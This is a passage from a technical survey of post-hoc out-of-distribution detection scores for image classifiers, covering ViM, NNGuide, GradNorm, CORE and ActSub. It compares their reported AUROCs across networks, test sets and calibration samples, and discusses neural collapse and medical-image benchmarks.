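In the worked example, the principal space consists of the first two coordinates, and the residual is the absolute value of the third. The third coordinate of the training features has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its average absolute value is 0.4. The largest logit averages about 6, so $\alpha$ is about 15.

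| Input | Energy | Residual | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| S | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 |
| R | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Q | 6.0 | 4 | −54.0 |

ViM ranks all three OOD inputs below P, which neither energy nor the residual does alone. But P lies exactly at a class mean. Ordinary training features have a scaled residual that averages 6 with a standard deviation of 4.5, far more than the gap of 1.8 between P and S. If OOD features scatter around S the way training features scatter around their class means, energy alone has an AUROC of 99.8% and ViM only about 62%.

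This problem is much smaller when the residual has many dimensions, because random variation averages out. With 1,048 independent directions of equal variance, the length of the residual would vary by only about 2%. Still, matching the averages of two scores doesn't control how much noise each one adds.

In Wang and colleagues' own tests, ViM had the highest average AUROC of nine scores on all six networks. On BiT it averaged 90.9%, compared with 86.6% for the Mahalanobis distance, 84.1% for the residual and 78.5% for energy. It beat the Mahalanobis distance by only 0.2 points on ViT-B/16 and on DeiT, and on DeiT its FPR95 of 70.0% was worse than MSP's 66.4%.

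ViM's weak point on BiT was iNaturalist, where residuals are small. Its AUROC of 89.3% was higher than that of energy or the residual, but KL matching reached 93.0%. Wang and colleagues also tried larger and smaller values of $\alpha$. They found it easy to tune $\alpha$ to a particular kind of OOD image, but hard to improve on the default for all test sets at once.

### NNGuide

Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, multiply energy by a similarity to training images. Let $E$ be the energy score and $h_i$ the feature of a training image. The NNGuide score is

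$$s_{\text{NNG}} = E(h)\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in \text{top } k} E(h_i)\cos(h, h_i)$$

The sum runs over the $k$ training images with the largest values of $E(h_i)\cos(h,h_i)$. An OOD image gets a lower score if it has high energy but its features point away from the training features. The factor $E(h_i)$ gives more weight to neighbours that the network classifies confidently, which reduces the influence of unusual training images. By default, $k = 10$ and the neighbours come from a random 1% of the training set.

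Park and colleagues compared this with simpler combinations on a ResNet-50. The table gives averages over five OOD sets, in percent.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 90.8 | 40.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.2 | 42.7 |
| Energy plus nearest neighbours | 92.3 | 34.0 |
| Energy times nearest neighbours | 92.2 | 33.5 |
| NNGuide without the factor $E(h_i)$ | 91.8 | 36.2 |
| NNGuide | 92.9 | 27.8 |

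A plain sum gives most of the gain in AUROC, and weighting the neighbours mainly improves FPR95. The weighted neighbour term alone, without the test image's energy, already has an FPR95 of 30.3%.

Park and colleagues also tried using the larger and the smaller of the nearest-neighbour and energy scores. The results almost exactly matched those of nearest neighbours and energy alone, as would happen if one score always exceeded the other. The comparison is therefore a poor test of either combination, because the two scores first need to be put on a common scale.

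NNGuide's advantage depends on the network. It raised the energy score's AUROC from 93.1% to 95.9% on RegNet, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but only from 85.5% to 86.4% on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Park and colleagues attribute the small gain to the ResNet-18's weaker features and classifier. They also found little benefit from applying the neighbour term to ViM, which already lowers the scores of images far from the training features.

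The product depends on a constant added to every logit, which cross-entropy doesn't determine. Adding 10 to every bias changes neither the probabilities nor the order of the energy scores. But it shrinks the relative differences between those scores, so the neighbour term has more influence on the product. ViM has the same problem. In the worked example, adding 10 would raise $\alpha$ from 15 to 40 and give the residual more weight.

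### GradNorm

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, score an image by the size of a gradient. They take the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the softmax probabilities and the uniform distribution, and argue that its gradient is larger for ID images. For the last layer, we can write the score in closed form. Apart from a constant, the divergence of $p$ from uniform is $-\frac{1}{C}\sum_c \log p_c$. Its derivative with respect to the logit $l_c$ is $p_c - 1/C$, so its derivative with respect to the weight $W_{cj}$ is $(p_c - 1/C)\,h_j$. Adding up the absolute values gives

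$$s_{\text{GN}} = \Big(\sum_j |h_j|\Big)\Big(\sum_c \Big|p_c - \frac{1}{C}\Big|\Big)$$

GradNorm is the size of the feature times the distance of $p$ from the uniform distribution, so it can be computed without a backward pass. Yang and colleagues, however, include a backward pass in their estimate that GradNorm takes about 1 millisecond per image.

With many classes, the second factor hardly varies. For 1,000 classes its maximum is 1.998, and a prediction split equally among ten classes gives 1.98. On ImageNet, GradNorm therefore ranks most images by the size of their features. In the worked example, Q scores 10.9 and P only 6.9, because Q's null-space component makes its feature larger.

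Feature size separates ID from OOD images on some networks but not on others, which may explain why GradNorm's results vary so much between networks. In Park and colleagues' tests, its AUROC was 93.0% on ResNet-50, slightly above NNGuide's, but 63.0% on RegNet.

### CORE

CORE splits the feature before scoring it. If $w_{\hat y}$ is the row of $W$ for the predicted class, the two parts are

$$h_\parallel = \frac{h\cdot w_{\hat y}}{\|w_{\hat y}\|^2}\,w_{\hat y}, \qquad h_\perp = h - h_\parallel$$

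Yang and colleagues average $h_\perp$ over the training images of each class $c$ and scale the average to length 1, which gives a typical direction $\mu_c$. The score for a test image has two terms:

$$s_{\text{CORE}} = \frac{E(h) - m_E}{\sigma_E} + \frac{\cos(h_\perp, \mu_{\hat y}) - m_{\cos}}{\sigma_{\cos}}$$

The means $m$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ come from ID training images. This standardization removes the arbitrary constant that affects NNGuide and ViM. It also raises the average AUROC by 2.8 points over a sum of the raw scores. About 13 training images per class were enough on ImageNet.

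The next table shows what each term contributes. The AUROCs are percentages averaged over eight OOD sets. The last column gives the correlation between the two terms on ID images.

| Network and ID data | Energy | Cosine | CORE | Gain over the better term | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 | 1.8 | 0.08 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 3.6 | 0.49 |
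| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 2.4 | 0.32 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 2.0 | 0.07 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 2.5 | 0.06 |
| Mean | 80.6 | 81.3 | 84.9 | – | – |

The sum beats both terms on every network. Yang and colleagues explain this by arguing that energy and the cosine fail on different images, since $h_\parallel$ and $h_\perp$ are perpendicular. In their main text, they report correlations between the two scores of 0.30 for ResNet-18 with house numbers and 0.40 for ResNet-50 with ImageNet-O. Both values come from plots that show ID and OOD images together, and mixing the two groups can raise a correlation because both scores tend to be higher for ID images.

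Perpendicular vectors can be statistically dependent, for example when their lengths rise and fall together. The correlations also don't predict the gains, because the WideResNet has both the highest correlation and the largest gain.

Yang and colleagues also describe the sum as a logical "or" that flags an image if either term is unusually low. The minimum of the two terms fits that description better, because in a sum a high energy can compensate for a low cosine. They tested a smooth version of the minimum, which averaged 83.8%, so letting the terms compensate for each other seems to help.

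### Whether logits depend on the perpendicular part

The CORE paper calls the signal in $h_\perp$ "invisible to logit-based methods". That is true only of the part of $h_\perp$ inside the null space of $W$, because the rest affects the logits of other classes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this "cross-talk". Because of it, a change in $h_\perp$ usually changes the energy too.

In the worked example, the first class has typical direction $\mu_1 = (0, 1, 0)$. The classes tie on S, so the table assigns S to the first.

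| Input | $h_\perp$ | Cosine | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| Q | (0, 1, 4) | 0.24 | 6.0 |
| R | (0, −3, 0) | −1.00 | 2.0 |
| S | (0, 3.5, 0) | 1.00 | 4.2 |

R has a low cosine because its second coordinate, the logit of the second class, is −3. Q is the only input whose low cosine comes from the null space.

ViT-B/16 normally has no null space, so one could compute its cosine from the logits alone. Swin-B has 1,024 features, which leaves a null space of only about 24 dimensions. Yet the cosine beat energy by 3.0 points on ViT-B/16 and 4.2 on Swin-B, compared with 2.3 on ResNet-50, whose null space has more than 1,000 dimensions. The cosine's success on the transformers must therefore come mostly from using the information in the logits differently than energy does.

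A simpler account is that CORE adds a class-specific feature score to energy. Averaging $h_\perp$ over a class gives the class mean without its component along one direction. On the ImageNet networks, whose features have 768 to 2,048 dimensions, the cosine therefore compares the image with the mean of its predicted class in all but one dimension. Showing that the split matters would require comparing CORE with energy plus the cosine between the whole feature and the whole class mean. Yang and colleagues' ablations don't include this combination.

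### ActSub

Zöngür and colleagues split the feature by how strongly each direction affects the logits. Their method, ActSub, has four steps:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition $W = U\Sigma V^\top$. The "decisive" component of a feature lies in the $k$ directions with the largest singular values, and the "insignificant" component in all the others, including the null space. Choose $k$ so that the two components of training features have about the same average length.
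2. Compare the insignificant component with those of a random 10% of the training images. If $\bar c$ is the average cosine with the most similar ones, the first score is $s_{\text{ins}} = -\log(1-\bar c)$.
3. Apply SCALE or another shaping rule to the decisive component and compute the energy, $s_{\text{dec}}$.
4. Multiply the two scores, with an exponent that sets their relative influence:
$$s_{\text{ActSub}} = s_{\text{dec}}\cdot s_{\text{ins}}^{\lambda}$$

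The third step addresses a weakness of the shaping rules. Two features that differ only in the null space have the same logits, but their largest activations may be in different positions, so ASH and SCALE can treat them differently. Removing the insignificant component before shaping prevents most of this.

The table gives AUROCs in percent for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
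|---|---|---|
| Energy | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| SCALE on the whole feature | 81.4 | 96.5 |
| Insignificant component only | 67.5 | 92.7 |
| Decisive component with SCALE only | 84.9 | 93.6 |
| ActSub | 84.2 | 97.0 |
| ActSub with the whole feature in step 2 | 84.1 | 96.0 |

Compared with ordinary SCALE, ActSub lowered FPR95 from 59.8% to 52.6% on near-OOD sets and from 16.5% to 14.3% on far-OOD sets. The near-OOD gain comes from the decisive component, and multiplying its score by the other component's score slightly reduces that gain. On far-OOD images, each component alone does worse than ordinary SCALE, but the product of their scores does better.

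The last row is the kind of control that CORE lacks. Using the whole feature for the cosine makes results 1 point worse on far-OOD images and almost no worse on near-OOD images, so this part of the split has a fairly small effect.

The choice of cutoff between strong and weak directions matters more. When Zöngür and colleagues put only the null space into the insignificant component, ActSub's near-OOD AUROC fell from 84.2% to 80.0%, while its far-OOD AUROC hardly changed. Directions with small but non-zero singular values apparently interfere with SCALE on near-OOD images.

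ActSub requires more tuning than CORE. Zöngür and colleagues chose $\lambda$ on OOD validation images, setting it to 2 for ResNet-50 and 0.5 for MobileNetV2. SCALE alone does badly on ViT-B/16, where ActSub raised SCALE's near-OOD AUROC from 59.0% to 77.1% and its far-OOD AUROC from 75.2% to 90.6%. Replacing SCALE with GEN in ActSub gave 78.5% and 91.6%, but the relative Mahalanobis distance alone did better, with 80.1% and 92.6%.

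### When adding scores helps

Li and colleagues doubt that any score from an ordinary classifier can detect OOD inputs reliably. To test whether feature and logit scores fail on different images, they normalized the Mahalanobis score and MSP and added them. On Textures, the sum beat both scores for some networks. On iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, it had no clear advantage, and ViM didn't consistently beat the single scores either.

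A simple model shows why adding a good score to a weak one can make detection worse. Suppose two standardized scores are independent and normally distributed, and OOD images score lower than ID images by $\delta_1$ standard deviations on the first and $\delta_2$ on the second. With $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function, the AUROC is $\Phi(\delta_1/\sqrt2)$ for the first score and $\Phi((\delta_1+\delta_2)/2)$ for the sum. The sum is better than the first score only if

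$$\delta_2 > (\sqrt2 - 1)\,\delta_1 \approx 0.41\,\delta_1$$

If $\delta_1$ is 2, the first score has an AUROC of 92%. Adding an equally good score raises it to 98%, but adding one that doesn't separate the images at all lowers it to 84%, because that score adds noise and no signal. Which case applies depends on the OOD images, so it can't be determined from ID data alone.

CORE's results are a partial answer to Li and colleagues. On average, its sum beat each term alone on all five networks, including two transformers, with equal weights and no tuning on OOD data. Changing the weights to 30% and 70% in either direction lowered performance by less than a point on average. Useful combinations therefore aren't limited to a few networks or to textures.

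However, these are averages over eight test sets, and the individual results fit Li and colleagues' objection better. CORE did worse than plain energy on six of the 40 pairs of network and OOD set, and five of those six were near-OOD. With ResNet-50 on SSB-Hard, for example, adding the cosine lowered the AUROC from 70.3% to 67.6%. Yang and colleagues note that the cosine becomes less useful when OOD images are very close to the training classes, because their $h_\perp$ points in much the same direction as that of the training classes.

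A detector can perform nearly as well as CORE without combining stages. The normalized Mahalanobis distance uses only features, and its average AUROC in the same experiments was 83.6%, 1.3 points below CORE's.

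## Which stage does best on which networks and inputs

The best stage depends on the network and the inputs. On one ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the normalized Mahalanobis distance, which uses features, has an AUROC of 98.6% on Textures, compared with 84.9% for energy, which uses logits. On SSB-Hard, the Mahalanobis distance has only 59.0%, compared with 70.3% for energy. The ranking also changes between networks, and even between two sets of weights for the same architecture.

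### Sixteen scores in five settings

Yang and colleagues compared CORE with 16 earlier scores in five settings: a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-50, a ViT-B/16 and a Swin-B trained on ImageNet. They tested each network on eight OOD sets. The table gives AUROC in percent for CORE and 14 of the earlier scores, both as an average over the five settings and in each score's worst setting. ComboOOD adds a Mahalanobis distance to a nearest-neighbour distance and uses every activation layer.

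| Source | Score | Average | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Largest probability | 79.2 | 74.4 (WideResNet) |
| Logits | Energy | 80.6 | 77.2 (WideResNet) |
| Logits | Largest logit | 81.0 | 77.2 (WideResNet) |
| Features | Nearest neighbours | 72.7 | 44.8 (ViT) |
| Features | Mahalanobis | 74.5 | 63.6 (ResNet-50) |
| Features | Kernel PCA, Gaussian | 79.9 | 74.4 (WideResNet) |
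| Features | Normalized Mahalanobis | 83.6 | 80.9 (WideResNet) |
| Features, several layers | ComboOOD | 80.5 | 71.2 (ViT) |
| Edited features | ASH | 66.4 | 36.8 (ViT) |
| Edited features | SCALE | 80.4 | 71.0 (ViT) |
| Edited features | ReAct | 82.2 | 75.9 (WideResNet) |
| Combination | GradNorm | 58.7 | 39.3 (Swin) |
| Combination | ViM | 81.6 | 77.4 (ViT) |
| Combination | NNGuide | 83.0 | 79.0 (WideResNet) |
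| Combination | CORE | 84.9 | 80.8 (WideResNet) |

The differences among feature scores are much larger than the differences between stages. The four scores that use only the last feature average 77.7%, below the energy score, but one of them beats every probability and logit score. Probability and logit scores are rarely the best, but they never do very badly here.

In Yang and colleagues' results, CORE ties with the normalized Mahalanobis distance in the worst case, at 80.8% against 80.9%, though they describe CORE as having the best worst case as well as the best average. The WideResNet is the worst setting for eight of the 15 scores. Its weights come from a library of robust models and were trained with heavy augmentation, so it may not represent ordinary WideResNets.

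### How calibration data changes the ranking

On the ImageNet networks, Yang and colleagues gave every score that needs calibration data the same sample of about 12,800 training images, or 13 per class. They then repeated the test for six of the scores with the whole training set. Each arrow in the table goes from the AUROC with 1% of the training images to the AUROC with all of them. The last column combines these results with those for CIFAR-100, which already used all the training images.

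| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | Average of five settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 73.0 → 79.5 | 44.8 → 77.8 | 83.6 → 85.9 | 72.7 → 81.1 |
| ComboOOD | 76.7 → 82.4 | 71.2 → 83.7 | 81.7 → 89.9 | 80.5 → 85.8 |
| ViM | 82.4 → 83.0 | 77.4 → 78.1 | 89.6 → 90.4 | 81.6 → 82.1 |
| NNGuide | 85.9 → 84.6 | 80.0 → 79.5 | 88.8 → 89.5 | 83.0 → 82.8 |
| Normalized Mahalanobis | 82.5 → 83.9 | 84.1 → 84.8 | 89.3 → 90.2 | 83.6 → 84.2 |
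| CORE | 86.7 → 87.5 | 84.3 → 85.1 | 90.7 → 91.0 | 84.9 → 85.3 |

When the methods use all the data instead of 1%, nearest neighbours goes from well below energy to slightly above it, and ComboOOD overtakes CORE, so CORE's first place overall depends on the small calibration sample. On the three ImageNet networks alone, CORE still leads, and its average with 1% of the data (87.2%) is higher than any competitor's with 100%. ComboOOD's advantage comes from CIFAR-100, mostly from three far-OOD sets on which it reaches 98% to 99% with the ResNet-18.

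Yang and colleagues attribute the failure of nearest neighbours on the ViT to hubs. They may be right, but the AUROC changes oddly with the number of training images, falling from 44.8% with 1% of them to 37.0% with 10%, then rising to 77.8% with all of them. Swin-B shows a similar dip at 10%. NNGuide, which also searches for neighbours among these features but multiplies the result by energy, stays near 80% throughout. The best number of neighbours, $k$, depends on the sample size, so the choice of $k$ may contribute to the failure.

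### The choice of test sets

The next table compares energy with the normalized Mahalanobis distance on each ImageNet test set, using Yang and colleagues' results with the 1% sample. SUN and Places contain photographs of scenes.

| Test set | ResNet-50: energy | Distance | ViT-B/16: energy | Distance | Swin-B: energy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 70.3 | 59.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 79.1 | 79.9 |
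| NINCO | 79.5 | 77.0 | 77.8 | 84.5 | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Places | 82.1 | 73.6 | 77.1 | 77.6 | 77.0 | 80.8 |
| SUN | 84.9 | 79.8 | 81.3 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 82.9 |
| iNaturalist | 91.3 | 88.4 | 87.4 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 98.8 |
| OpenImage-O | 88.3 | 88.3 | 81.2 | 91.5 | 90.7 | 96.3 |
| ImageNet-O | 75.0 | 95.3 | 78.9 | 85.5 | 82.8 | 93.3 |
| Textures | 84.9 | 98.6 | 79.4 | 86.7 | 81.8 | 91.2 |

On ResNet-50, the two scores have almost the same average, 82.0% and 82.5%, because energy leads by an average of 7 points on the first four sets and the distance leads by 8 on the last four. Testing on only one of these halves would make one score look clearly better. The way Hendrycks and colleagues selected the images in ImageNet-O also favours the distance.

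On the two transformers, the feature distance does best in almost every comparison and never trails by more than a point. Its weakness on near-OOD images and scenes with other networks is therefore not a general property of feature scores.

Wang and colleagues had found the same kind of trade-off in 2022, when they sorted scores by source. Their results for BiT and ViT-B/16 include these AUROCs:

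| Score | BiT: Textures | BiT: iNaturalist | ViT: Textures | ViT: iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 79.8 | 87.9 | 87.1 | 96.1 |
| KL matching | 86.9 | 93.0 | 88.8 | 96.9 |
| Energy | 81.1 | 84.5 | 93.4 | 98.7 |
| Residual | 97.7 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 98.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 97.3 | 85.7 | 94.2 | 99.5 |

On BiT, the feature scores clearly do best on Textures, and KL matching is far ahead on iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues explain that logits and probabilities omit null-space variation, while the residual ignores class information. This explanation fits the residual well but energy less well, since energy uses class information and still does slightly worse than the Mahalanobis distance on iNaturalist. KL matching's advantage must therefore come partly from its formula.

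The gaps are much smaller on the ViT. Averaged over the four test sets, the nine scores' AUROCs range from 77.3% to 90.9% on BiT and from 89.4% to 96.2% on the ViT. Wang and colleagues attribute the ViT's higher AUROCs to its broader pretraining. But broader pretraining doesn't always close the gap between stages. On their Swin Transformer, which was pretrained on the same larger collection as the ViT, the residual averaged 92.9% and energy 87.8%.

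Textures is the only dataset where the ViT's residual does worse than BiT's. Wang and colleagues suggest that this ViT responds strongly to local patches, so a close-up of a surface can resemble part of a familiar object.

### Two networks called ViT-B/16

The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 96.0% on ViT-B/16 in Wang and colleagues' tests, but 77.2% in Yang and colleagues' tests.

About 7 of the 19 points of difference come from the test sets. Yang and colleagues also used SSB-Hard, NINCO, SUN and Places, which are harder, and their average is 84.0% on the four sets that both papers share.

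The calibration samples also differ, with 200,000 images in one case and 12,800 in the other, but this probably matters less. Calibrating on the whole training set improved the normalized distance by only 0.7 points on this ViT, although Yang and colleagues didn't repeat that test for the unnormalized distance. Energy also drops on the four shared sets, from 94.9% to 81.7%, even though it needs no calibration data.

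The remaining possible explanation is the weights. Wang and colleagues used the official release, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while Yang and colleagues took theirs from timm, a library that offers several versions of this architecture. Fine-tuning alone can make a large difference, as Müller and Hein found with two ViT-B/16 models that had the same pretrained weights. Pretraining probably matters too. DeiT has essentially the same architecture but was trained only on ImageNet-1k, and the Mahalanobis distance averaged 85.0% on it in Wang and colleagues' tests.

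In *MOODv2*, Li and colleagues compared transformers with different pretraining on the same four test sets. The table gives the average AUROC for each stage's scores, with ReAct counted as a feature score.

| Pretraining | Probabilities | Logits | Features | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (ViT) | 78.5 | 70.6 | 76.9 | 77.7 |
| Contrastive (MoCo v3) | 78.4 | 70.6 | 72.5 | 72.1 |
| Contrastive (DINOv2) | 59.6 | 60.7 | 63.6 | 61.3 |
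| Filling in hidden patches (BEiT) | 89.5 | 89.8 | 93.3 | 95.7 |

Changing the network shifts the results in every column by at least 20 points, while the three single stages differ by at most 8 points within a row. The best stage also changes, from probabilities with the ViT to features with BEiT. Li and colleagues credit BEiT's pretraining task, which forces the network to represent whole images and not just the patterns that separate classes. Released models like these can also differ in their training data and fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining task. Their ViT is also a different model from the one Wang and colleagues tested, and its logit scores average 70.6%, about 24 points lower on the same datasets.

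### One architecture, 56 training recipes

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) removed most of this confusion by holding the architecture and training dataset constant. They tested 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet, that differed only in how they were trained. The training methods included adversarial training, many kinds of augmentation, contrastive pretraining and longer schedules.

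Average AUROC for detecting OOD inputs rose with classifier accuracy among models up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 (76.2%), with a rank correlation of 0.38. Among more accurate models, the correlation was −0.08, which is close to zero, so further accuracy probably stopped helping but did little harm on average.

Individual scores varied widely around the average. SCALE and ReAct got clearly worse on the most accurate models, while GEN hardly changed and KL matching didn't decline. Krumpl and colleagues found that training recipes with strong regularization, such as blending pairs of images, compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logit, so ID and OOD images overlap more. They conclude that scores based on the model's output or on particular activation patterns decline more than scores based on feature geometry. But GEN and KL matching use only the output, so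 the stage a score uses doesn't predict whether it declines. Scores that depend on the size of the largest logit or on a few high activations seem more likely to decline than those that use the whole probability distribution.

### Rank tests on a CNN and a ViT

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared about 20 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a pretrained ViT that they fine-tuned. The ID data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the 20 broader categories of CIFAR-100, and TinyImageNet (200 classes). They sorted the OOD sets into near, mid and far groups by distance from the ID images in CLIP's feature space. For the CIFAR networks, other object photographs are near, house numbers and the scene photographs of LSUN and iSUN are mid, and textures and the scenes of Places are far.

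Their main measure is AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve. A system accepts images in order of their score, and AUGRC averages the share of all test images that it accepts wrongly, over every possible number of accepted images. For OOD detection, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier left out the ID images that the network misclassified, so the only wrong acceptances are OOD images. If these make up a share $\pi$ of the test images, then

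$$\text{AUGRC} = \pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUROC}) + \frac{\pi^2}{2}$$

On any one test set, AUGRC therefore ranks scores in the same order as AUROC. They also used an older version, AURC, which divides the number of wrong acceptances by the number of accepted images and can rank scores differently.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared the scores by rank, because raw values aren't comparable across datasets. They ranked the scores within each "block", which is one combination of test set, training method, measure and training run. They then used the Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed more than expected by chance, and pairwise tests, corrected for the number of comparisons, to identify groups of scores that weren't statistically distinguishable. In an example that compared six scores over 15 blocks at finding misclassified CIFAR-10 images, GEN had an average rank of 1.7,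 the largest probability 3.1 and energy 5.5.

The table lists scores that often appeared in the top groups. CTM is the largest cosine between the feature and a row of $W$. fDBD is the average distance from the feature to the boundaries between the predicted class and the others, divided by the feature's distance from the mean training feature.

| Task | VGG-13 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified ID images | GEN, largest probability | GEN, largest probability, other entropies |
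| Near | Energy, largest logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA, ViM |
| Mid | NNGuide, CTM, fDBD | GradNorm, kernel PCA |
| Far | NNGuide, CTM, fDBD | GradNorm, kernel PCA, ViM |

On the CNN, softmax probabilities work best for detecting ordinary errors, logits for near-OOD images, and feature geometry for less familiar inputs. This shift toward geometry was clearest with many classes. On the ViT, the best scores use features however unfamiliar the input is.

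GradNorm's success on the ViT is surprising, since its average AUROC in Yang and colleagues' tests was 51.8% on ViT-B/16 and 39.3% on Swin-B. The likely reason is that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tested modified versions, which first project the feature onto the principal directions of the training features, either for all classes or for the predicted class. These versions did much better than the original on the ViT, so the result doesn't support using plain GradNorm on transformers.

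The rank tests probably overstate how certain the differences are. They treat blocks as independent, but many share a network or apply two measures to the same images. Two of the three training methods also change the loss, so the networks aren't all ordinary cross-entropy classifiers. TinyImageNet takes its classes from ImageNet, which the ViT could already classify well before fine-tuning.

### Neural collapse

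Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier explain these rankings with neural collapse, a pattern that often appears when a classifier keeps training long after it has fit its training data. The features of each class gather at the class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and point as far apart as possible, with a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ between any two. Each row of $W$ lines up with the mean of its class.

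If the collapse were complete, every ID image would have one of $C$ features, each with a largest cosine of 1 with the class directions. Any OOD feature pointing between those directions would have a smaller largest cosine, so CTM would detect it whatever its length.

Real networks collapse only partly. In the table, "alignment" is the cosine between $W$ and the matrix of class means, both flattened into vectors, and is 1 if they match. "Spread" is the variation within classes relative to the variation between them.

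| ID data | VGG-13: alignment | Spread | ViT: alignment | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.008 | 0.37 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 categories | 0.97 | 0.010 | 0.45 | 0.015 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.94 | 0.008 | 0.57 | 0.012 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.44 | 0.037 |

VGG-13 is close to collapse on TinyImageNet, where CTM does best. On CIFAR-100, its weights match the class means less well. The decision boundaries therefore contain information that the means lack, and fDBD joins the top group. The ViT keeps much of the structure it learned in pretraining. Its weights and class means point in quite different directions, so a single direction per class describes its features poorly. Kernel PCA can fit a more complicated shape.

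This explains the contrast between the CNN and the ViT reasonably well, but the differences between datasets less well. VGG-13 has the same alignment on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, but energy and the largest logit do best on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point to the angles between class means. They report that the cosines of these angles deviate from the ideal by 0.245 on CIFAR-10 and 0.076 on TinyImageNet.

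The CIFAR-10 value is hard to reconcile with the other reported measurements. With $C$ classes, the centred class means sum to zero, so if they are equally long, their average cosine is $-1/(C-1)$ whether or not the network has collapsed. The reported lengths are nearly equal, and the cosines vary by only 0.065 around their average, which is too little for a typical deviation of 0.245. The number of classes also rises from 10 to 200 between these datasets, and that alone could change which score does best. Testing one network on one dataset at different points in training would separate the effect of collapse from that of the number of classes.

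### Small images and medical images

The same trade-off is milder on the OpenOOD benchmarks for CIFAR. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROCs for nearest neighbours of 90.6% on near-OOD and 93.0% on far-OOD images with CIFAR-10, and 80.2% and 82.4% with CIFAR-100. These are 2 to 5 points higher than the AUROCs given earlier for the largest softmax probability, except on near-OOD images with CIFAR-100, where the two scores tie.

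Rankings from such benchmarks may not hold for other kinds of images. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 post-hoc scores on three medical tasks: recognising dividing cells in small crops of tissue images, identifying instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and telling Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition in brain scans. They found that the scores that worked best on natural images were often poor choices for these tasks. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's summary of the results, feature scores beat probability scores in most cases, while ViM and the residual were inconsistent. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes similar variation on industrial images.

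One reason may be the small number of classes. The brain-scan classifier has two classes and the cell classifier has three, so their probabilities contain only one and two free numbers, respectively. The features have far more dimensions in which an unfamiliar image can differ from the training images.

The medical benchmarks also define the task differently. Gutbrod and colleagues want a detector to flag scans from another machine or video frames with surgical smoke, even though the original labels still apply. These changes can leave an image no less like its class, so its logits may hardly change. Sensitivity to appearance is useful here, although it causes false alarms when a detector should accept such images.

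### Trade-offs between the stages

The table below summarizes what each kind of score needs and where it tends to succeed or fail. The times are Yang and colleagues' measurements for ResNet-50 on a GPU, excluding the time to run the network itself. They depend heavily on hardware and code. For example, Wang and colleagues' implementation of the Mahalanobis distance took about 120 milliseconds per image on a CPU, thousands of times as long as the time in the table.

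| Source | Access needed | Calibration data | Time per image | Typical strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Classifier output | None, except for KL matching | Under 0.001 ms | Misclassified ID images | Confident predictions on OOD images; ambiguous ID images |
| Logits | Logits | None | Under 0.001 ms | Near-OOD images on CNNs | Textures; differences in the null space |
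| Distances | Features | ID images, usually with labels | 0.01 ms for Mahalanobis, 0.34 ms for neighbours in a 1% sample | Textures; most inputs on pretrained transformers | Near-OOD images on ResNets; uneven feature norms; small samples |
| Residual | Features, $W$ and $b$ | ID images without labels | About 0.01 ms | Textures | Unfamiliar species on networks without broad pretraining |
| Edited features | Features, $W$ and $b$ | A few ID images for a threshold, or none | Under 0.001 ms | Scenes on ResNet-50 | Transformers, especially with ASH |
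| Combinations | Features and logits | ID images, sometimes with labels | Under 0.001 ms for CORE, 0.34 ms for NNGuide | Steady averages across networks | Inputs on which one part adds only noise |

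## What no score on these classifiers can detect

A score can miss an OOD input because its formula is poor, and a better formula can fix this. It can also miss one because the classifier gives the input nearly the same features as ID inputs, and then no score computed from those features can help. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that classifiers trained only on ID classes have both problems, and that even the problem of finding a good formula has no general solution without knowledge of the OOD inputs.

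### Unusual features and uncertain labels

A feature score measures how far an input's features are from those of the training images. A logit or probability score measures how uncertain the classifier is about which training class fits best. According to Li and colleagues, OOD detection needs the probability that the input came from another distribution, which neither kind of score measures.

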